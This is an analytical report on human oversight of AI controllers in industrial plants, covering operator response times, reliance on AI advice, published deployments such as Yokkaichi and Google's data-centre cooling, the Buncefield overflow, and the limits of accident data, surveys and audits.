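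Maintenance staff have relevant expertise, but experiments with them are hard to find. According to a survey, *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024), many explanations in this field are intended only for the model's designer. An earlier paper of the same name (2023) argues that success depends much more on what people do about alarms than on how accurate the alarms are. That is plausible, but testing it would require giving mechanics the same forecasts with and without explanations and counting the faults they find.

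**Enough time.** Checking a circuit board took about five seconds, and the workers had ten. The people in the simulated control room needed minutes.

### The time a person needs to step in

The tank shows how hard this last condition is to meet. The slower inlet valve takes 60 of the 100 seconds available at 8 m, which leaves the operator 40 seconds to notice the problem, work out the cause and act. In the formaldehyde experiment, even the shortest average time to a first step, 63 seconds with AI advice, was longer than that.

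Without AI, operators take an average of 339 seconds to correct the pressure fault. An operator who needs that long must start when the tank is still 339 + 60 = 399 seconds from the limit, so the alarm would have to sound at about 5 m. For someone one standard deviation slower, at 490 seconds, it would have to sound at 3.5 m, and an alarm at that level would sound during almost every filling.

These figures are only a rough guide, because closing one valve is simpler than diagnosing a formaldehyde plant and experienced operators are probably faster than students. On the other hand, the volunteers had just had an hour of training and knew that something was about to go wrong, which an operator in the tenth hour of a quiet night shift would not know.

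### Over-reliance, under-reliance and lost skill

Over-reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong. It is often a reasonable habit that rarely fails. If 195 of 200 predictions are correct, a worker who always agrees is right 97.5% of the time and saves a lot of effort. As the AI improves, checking catches fewer mistakes, and people get less practice at recognising them.

People also rely on AI too little. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* reports a simulated chemical-plant task in which participants estimated that a highly reliable aid was only about 75% reliable. Their opinion of it fell further after they experienced a failure, and they trusted a human adviser more than the AI. In a radiology study cited by *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), AI predictions did not improve average performance because the radiologists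 gave them too little weight.

Operators need to know when the AI is reliable, because a plant cannot solve both problems by encouraging more trust or less. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* adds that operators have to keep this knowledge up to date. If the supplier retrains the tank's controller every month, what an operator learned about its weaknesses in May may be wrong by July.

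Loss of manual skill is slower and harder to study. Suppose a crew of eight used to fill the tank by hand ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. If an AI controller takes over and returns to manual control only four times a year, each person fills the tank by hand once every two years on average. None of the experiments described here lasted long enough to measure the effect of so little practice, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that their 2026 estimates do not cover skill retention either. The lower situation awareness on the formaldehyde simulator appeared within an hour, but it is a different problem because those people had never run the plant alone.

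Some researchers doubt that more automation always makes people worse at handling its failures. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this prediction with expert operators on a full-scope simulator and, as the title indicates, did not find the expected trade-off. They consider the evidence for it weak in complex work. But the operators' skills were intact, so the experiment does not rule out a decline in skill over years. As a precaution, each person could be scheduled to do one manual filling per month, which for this crew of eight would be about 100 fillings a year, under 3% of the total.

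### When human approval is a real safeguard

Human approval can both prevent and cause mistakes. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the person stops, and *r* the share of correct outputs that the person stops. Approval prevents mistakes in *e* × *c* of all outputs and causes them in (1 − *e*) × *r*. The table applies these formulas to the experiments by Senoner and colleagues.

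| Per 100 decisions | Mistakes by the AI alone | Removed by people | Added by people | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, score only | 2.5 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Siemens, with heatmap | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Radiologists, score only | 10 | 5.8 | 24.8 | 29.1 |
| Radiologists, with heatmap | 10 | 5.1 | 16.1 | 21.0 |

Only the Siemens workers with heatmaps ended up with fewer mistakes than the AI made alone. But some mistakes do more harm than others. The radiologists' extra mistakes were false alarms, and they also found lesions that the AI missed. With the tank, refusing a harmless command delays the filling by a few minutes, while approving a harmful one can cause an overflow. A plant can accept many needless refusals as long as people stop a good share of the harmful commands.

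If *c* is close to zero, approval is a formality. Several things push it that way:

- **Volume.** An operator who has to approve a set point every minute will probably do so out of habit.
- **Shared information.** Even a careful operator will approve full inflow after reading the same stuck level sensor as the AI. The check adds something only if the person has another source, such as a second sensor or a sight glass.
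- **Pressure to agree.** If a supervisor questions every refusal and no approval, people soon stop refusing.

People add the most when their errors differ from the AI's. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that mixed groups of people and AI beat either alone for this reason. Operators can preserve that advantage by recording their own judgement before they see the AI's. This takes time, so it suits weekly maintenance planning better than responding to alarms.

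Plants can measure *c* instead of assuming it by mixing wrong recommendations in with correct ones on a training simulator and counting how many of the wrong ones operators stop. If a crew stops all of 30 independent errors, the plant can state with 95% confidence that the crew misses fewer than 10% of errors like these. However, people who know it is a test may pay more attention. Even a sound result would apply only to that crew, that display and that amount of time.

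By these standards, approval of the pump predictor's advice can be a real safeguard, because the planner has days to decide and can send a mechanic to examine the bearing without relying on the AI or its sensors. Approval of individual inflow commands near the top of the tank is a formality, however good the explanation, even if it satisfies a policy requiring human oversight.

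## Records from working plants: deployments, accidents and surveys

Companies have let AI control real equipment in data centres since about 2017 and in a chemical plant since 2022. Most of what they have published about it concerns savings. It is much harder to find out how often people stepped in or a safety trip activated, which an outsider would need to know to judge the guardrails.

### A distillation column in Japan

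ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi. Changes in the weather kept disturbing one of the plant's distillation columns. The ordinary controls could not both hold the liquid level steady and save energy, so operators set two valves by hand. In August 2020 the plant's staff and Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, began a project to have a controller trained by reinforcement learning set the valves instead. Two of the managers involved had served on the committee that wrote Japan's guidelines on AI reliability in plants.

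Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an interview with the plant's staff, describes how the AI was given control in steps. It first learned on a simulator, then recommended valve settings that operators entered themselves, and finally moved the valves directly for 35 days in January and February 2022. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023.

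The plant has separate safety instrumentation, and operators can stop the AI and return to the ordinary control system. On this column, however, the ordinary system had never managed the two valves by itself, so the fallback is manual control, which operators now have less reason to practise. The AI also operates both valves at once, which staff say a person cannot do.

During the 35 days, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were able to stop it but were evidently unsure whether they were allowed to. On a process as fast as the example tank, the phone call alone could use up the time available. It is unclear from the interview whether anyone stopped the AI. Staff say operators now feel comfortable with it, which may reflect good experience, habit or both.

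In a joint statement with ENEOS Materials, Yokogawa (2023) reported that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control, kept the product within specification and ran stably while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. According to a footnote, the 40% applies only to steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. The companies do not explain how they matched the periods they compared.

They also reported seeing no problems, and one member of staff put the controller's reliability at 100%. But by the 3/*T* rule, 840 hours without a failure show with 95% confidence only that failures come less often than once in 280 hours, or about 12 days. A full year without one lowers the upper bound to three failures a year. That rate may be good enough for a controller with an independent safety system behind it, but it is about 34 times the SIL 1 limit for continuous operation. The companies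 also do not define a "problem", and neither account gives the number of operator interventions or safety trips.

It is unclear how many hours belong to one model. The 2023 statement lists as a benefit that the same model stayed in use after the plant made modifications during a shutdown. According to the interview, a new version adjusted with data from the trial began operating in April 2022, after a shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but if they refer to the same one, the 35 days provide little evidence about the version that followed.

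### Google's data centres

Google's system also began as advisory AI. From 2016 it recommended cooling settings, which operators checked and applied. The operators found this too much work and asked whether they could get the same savings without doing it, so Google let the AI apply the settings itself.

Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how the closed-loop version works. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use. The system picks the action that should use the least energy within a set of safety limits. Eight mechanisms protect the equipment:

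- The AI discards actions when its confidence in them is low.
- The cloud software checks the chosen action against limits set by the operators, and the control system on site checks it again against its own.
- The cloud software and the site stay in constant communication.
- A monitor watches for violations of the safety limits.
- If the AI violates a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state.
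- The handover is gradual, to avoid sudden changes.
- Conventional rules can take over the cooling at any time.
- Operators can override the AI whenever they want.

The on-site check matters most because it does not depend on the cloud software being correct. Google also had an easier fallback than Yokkaichi, since its conventional rules could run the cooling without a person setting each valve. Google initially restricted the AI to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result.

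Gamble and Gao, who worked on the project, report that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% lower at launch and about 30% lower after nine months. The baseline was the data centres' own past performance, so better equipment, a different computing load or the weather could account for part of the improvement, although the AI's use of cold winter air to chill the water was a real achievement. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local check rejected an action, the system fell back or an operator took over, so their account does not show whether the eight mechanisms acted every day or never had to act.

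Reviewers disagree about what kind of AI this was. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) calls it reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source, because it may have been predictive control. Gamble and Gao describe networks that forecast the effects of actions and software that picks the best one, which fits predictive control well.

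Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind later tested a reinforcement-learning controller with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls, at two sites: the cooling plant of a university campus and one serving a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%. These are smaller than the 30% from the data centres but more convincing, because the experimenters compared the AI with Trane's existing controller in live A/B tests instead of with past years. According to the economics survey, the AI kept to the comfort limits about as often as the existing controller did. The survey treats the results as two field experiments, not as evidence of a broad rollout.

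### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco announced that AI was controlling acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where a liquid called amine takes acid gases out of natural gas. Several coordinated controllers run the process, based on the same algorithm as in Yokkaichi. The companies call them "agents", but they are not language models. As in Yokkaichi, the controllers learned on a simulator first. Yokogawa then introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply.

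In an announcement carried by Gas Processing News, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), the companies reported using 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, with a "significant decrease" in manual intervention. They called these results initial, said a detailed evaluation was still under way, and did not name the baseline. They also gave no figure for manual interventions, which would show how much the plant still depends on its operators.

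A year later, Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that the new version of CENTUM, its main plant control system, would include AI functions as standard from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote for a French news site, describes an "AI control block" that runs inside the same field controller as the ordinary control loops. Operators follow it on their usual screens. The summary also describes a second function, which estimates quantities such as a concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows, and displays the weight of each input.

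If that description is right, closed-loop AI has moved down to the level of the plant's local controllers. CISA's guidance from a year earlier listed only small models at that level, for tasks such as anomaly detection. Running the AI there makes it simpler to install, but one crash could stop both the AI and its conventional fallback, which was the weakness of the original Simplex design. The displayed weights are a form of feature attribution and have the limits described earlier.

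Le Fil IA also mentions more than 30,000 CENTUM systems installed since 1975. That figure indicates the size of Yokogawa's potential market, not how many plants use AI control. In the same month, *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) described reinforcement learning as still rare in process control and attributed this to a lack of certification. That explanation supports the paper's own proposal, a test that limits the chance of approving an unsafe controller and keeps a conventional one in charge if the new one is not approved. Cost, a lack of simulators or satisfaction with existing controls could also explain slow adoption.

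| Deployment | Who reported the result | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi distillation column | Supplier and plant owner | Earlier manual control | 40% less steam for holding the level |
| Google data centres | Developer and owner | Performance before AI control | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling |
| Two commercial cooling plants | Developers and controls supplier | Existing controller, in live A/B tests | 9% and 13% less energy |
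| Fadhili gas plant | Supplier and plant owner | Not stated | 10–15% less amine and steam |

Every result in the table comes from an organisation with an interest in success. The figures may still be accurate, since a plant owner has little reason to keep paying for a controller that wastes steam. Selection is a greater problem. Suppose twenty plants try AI control, fifteen switch it off within a year without reporting it, and the other five issue press releases. A reader who saw only those releases would badly overestimate the technology, even if all five were accurate.

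### Buncefield: two conventional safeguards fail

Accidents leave better records than successes because investigators can demand documents and question staff. The overflow at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005 is especially relevant to the example tank, although it involved no AI. The depot had a level gauge with alarms and an independent switch to stop the flow, and neither worked.

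The main source is *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority, which comprised the two British regulators that investigated the accident, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency. On the evening of 10 December, petrol began flowing through a pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 03:05 the level reading froze while the tank kept filling. The gauge had three alarms set at different heights, but all three used the frozen reading, so none sounded. The independent switch, set higher, should have closed the pipeline valves, but it did not respond either.

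Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 05:37. A vapour cloud grew to about 360 metres across, and people outside the depot noticed it before the control room did. At 06:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud, which exploded almost immediately. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

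#### The gauge

The control room had two and a half hours from when the level reading froze until the tank overflowed. If the pipeline's whole flow of at least 550 m³ an hour went into the tank and nothing drained out, about 1,400 m³ entered in that time, so almost a quarter of the tank was still empty when the reading froze. The level should have risen by about 1.5% of the tank's capacity every ten minutes, so comparing the flow with the level reading could have exposed the fault early.

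The supervisors could not easily make that comparison, because they had no access to the flow data for this pipeline. They did not know that the flow had risen to 900 m³ an hour shortly before the explosion. No alarm sounded to warn them that the level and filling data disagreed. The investigators say that later versions of the gauge system could raise such an alarm. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) instead says that the depot already had one, but that staff had apparently not set it up correctly for Tank 912 that night.

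The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never established the cause. The 14 failures were not in the depot's electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

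A monitoring system of the kind described earlier would probably have flagged the frozen reading, and that alone might have prevented the accident. But the supervisors already knew the gauge was unreliable, and one had asked for a back-up switch because of it. Nobody at the depot had both the time and the authority to fix the problem.

#### The switch

The independent switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in its working position. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not make this clear to the installer or the depot. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, so they did not fit it. After each periodic test, the lever stayed in the position that disabled the switch or was free to fall into it.

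The 300 successful tests of the example trip put an upper bound on its failure rate only if the trip is back in service after each test. At Buncefield the test could leave the switch disabled, so even a perfect test record would not have shown whether the switch would work afterwards. A plant can guard against this by having a second person confirm after every test that the device is ready to act.

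The two safeguards were separate devices and failed for different reasons, but they were not fully independent. Motherwell had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the depot's management did not track faults in either. The gauge failed 14 times in 102 days, or about 50 times a year. If one in 50 of those failures went unnoticed until the tank was full, the switch would have to act once a year. A switch that fails on 1% of demands would allow one overflow a century, while a disabled switch would allow one every year.

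#### The people in the control room

Operators were supposed to be a further safeguard, but the depot's displays and controls made it hard for them to notice a problem or stop the flow. They could fully view only one tank at a time, and on the night of the accident the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. They relied on alarms when filling tanks, so the absence of an alarm seemed normal. The screen showed a red emergency stop button for the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. To stop the flow in this pipeline, operators would have had to phone another terminal or use a manual call point on a neighbouring site.

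The supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes totalling 84 hours in seven days. The amount of fuel passing through the depot had quadrupled since the late 1960s. The supervisors had brought in a small alarm clock, partly to remind them when a tank was nearly full. Human oversight here, like the stop button, was largely nominal.

HSE's *Buncefield response* records convictions of five companies and almost £10 million in fines and costs. The judge attributed the failings less to cost-cutting than to slackness, inefficiency and complacency. The lessons investigators found about preventing major accidents were all well known already, but people had not followed them.

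An AI controller that relied on the same gauge would not have changed the outcome, even though its supplier could truthfully have cited an independent switch and trained people watching. For the same reason, the separate safety instrumentation in Yokkaichi or Fadhili is reassuring only to the extent that somebody checks its condition.

### Causes of control-system failures

One accident cannot show which kinds of mistakes are common. HSE analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and assigned each a primary cause. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentages below, and the numbers of incidents are calculated from them.

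| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

FMLink concludes that about three-fifths of the failures were built in before operation began. That matches the combined share for specification and design. Including installation and commissioning raises the share to 65%.

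The specification figure matters because the proofs and formal checks described earlier cannot correct a wrongly specified limit. Changes after commissioning, the second-largest cause, may become more important with AI because a supplier may retrain a model far more often than it would change a conventional controller.

These inferences need some caution because the sample is small and old. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share for specification could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. The analysis dates from the first edition of 1995, according to HSE's *Out of control* (2003). HSE maintains that the findings still apply despite advances in technology, which is plausible for mistakes in specification but has not been tested with AI. The figures are also shares of failures, not failure rates, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a badly specified system fails.

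Recording a single primary cause for each accident can also hide other causes. At Buncefield, the switch was poorly designed, the installer misunderstood it, and tests left it disabled. An analyst could reasonably file the accident under design, installation or maintenance, and in a sample of 34, that choice would change a category's share by about three percentage points.

An article from SOE, a British society of engineers, also points to neglected safeguards. In discussing HSE's analysis of 100 serious incidents, it describes an engineer who opened an interlocked gate and entered a machine. The interlock had failed, and the machine restarted. The article recommends periodic checks of interlocks and emergency stops, but notes that these are not always done.

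### Deciding whether AI caused an accident

An accident at a plant that uses AI may not have been caused by the AI. Suppose the example tank overflows because its level sensor and its trip both fail while the AI controller is filling it. A conventional controller with the same sensor would also have overfilled the tank, as happened at Buncefield, but reporters may well call the overflow an AI accident.

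The opposite mistake, overlooking the AI's role in an accident, is harder to notice. Suppose a retrained controller sets off the trip 20 times as often as before, and one day the valve sticks. Investigators may record only a mechanical failure, but they could see from the log of earlier trips and the model versions that the AI had made an overflow far more likely.

A sound investigation therefore replays the event with the plant's previous controller in place of the AI, and checks whether the AI had changed how often the safeguards had to act. Until someone with access to the logs and the model has done both, any claim that AI did or did not cause an accident is unproven, whether it comes from an injured worker, a competitor, a newspaper or the AI's supplier.

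Confirming the causes of an accident can take years. Buncefield's investigators could not publish everything they knew about the root causes until the criminal proceedings ended, and the court passed sentence in July 2010, more than four and a half years after the explosion. At that pace, the full causes of an accident in late 2026 would become public in mid-2031. A low number of confirmed AI accidents today would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

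The categories in accident databases can also hide the role of AI. A study from the French state database ARIA (2015) covers monitoring and control errors in accidents up to the end of 2012. It divides monitoring errors into perception, interpretation, decision-making and execution, and lists root causes such as programming, system design and the layout of workplaces and screens. These categories suit AI fairly well, because a model can also misread a sensor or choose the wrong action. But none is specific to AI, so an analyst would probably file a faulty model under programming or system design, and a later search for AI accidents would miss it.

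ARIA's sample contains only accidents with enough detail to explain what happened. This is sensible for finding causes but favours serious, well-investigated events. Near misses are the least likely to appear, since plants have little reason to publicise them and the EU's reporting duty does not cover them. To calculate an accident rate, an outsider also needs to know how many hours AI has controlled equipment, which companies rarely have a reason to publish.

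### What surveys and audits record

Surveys can cover plants that have had no accident and issued no press release. Researchers can use them to ask how many firms monitor their AI, can explain its outputs or have tested a fallback. But the answers record only what someone at the firm believes or is willing to say. Buncefield shows that an honest answer can be badly wrong about the condition of the plant. The survey answers below are invented, but the findings come from the investigators.

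| Survey question | Plausible answer before the accident | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tank have an independent overfill switch? | Yes | It was inoperable |
| Do you test the switch? | Yes, periodically | The tests left it disabled or liable to become so |
| Can operators stop the flow from the control room? | Yes, with a button on the screen | Nobody had connected the button |
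| Do you log equipment faults? | Yes, electronically | The log did not include the gauge's 14 failures |
| Has an outside body audited the site? | Yes | Management apparently did little about the auditors' advice on contractors |

Survey results also depend on who responds. The supervisors knew how often the gauge stuck, but the operations manager did not. A survey sent to head offices would have missed the problem, and one sent to chief technology officers today may miss that an operator has learned to ignore the AI's alarms.

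The wording of survey questions matters just as much. A plant could answer yes to "Do you monitor your AI?" if it has anything from a trip that acts within seconds to a report that somebody opens once a quarter. A survey could instead ask when the plant last ran without its AI and for how long, which is harder to answer with a policy document. It could also ask whether anyone has checked an explanation against the model, not only whether the software displays one.

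Firms that take safety seriously are probably more willing to reply to surveys about it. Suppose a researcher writes to 1,000 firms, 200 answer, and 160 of those say they have tested a fallback. The published figure would be 80%. If only 30% of the 800 firms that didn't answer have tested one, the true figure is (160 + 240) ÷ 1,000, or 40%. The sponsor can also bias the result in either direction. A supplier of monitoring software benefits from a survey that finds little monitoring, while a trade association resisting new rules benefits from one that finds a lot.

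Audits avoid some of these problems because the auditor can ask for proof, but much depends on what the auditor examines. Independent auditors had looked at Buncefield's management systems, and the depot had claimed in its safety report to the regulator that the walls around its tanks met industry codes. During the fire the walls leaked at the joints, and staff had already seen some of those joints leak. To audit a fallback properly, somebody has to be in the control room when the crew switches the AI off and check whether the process stays within its limits.
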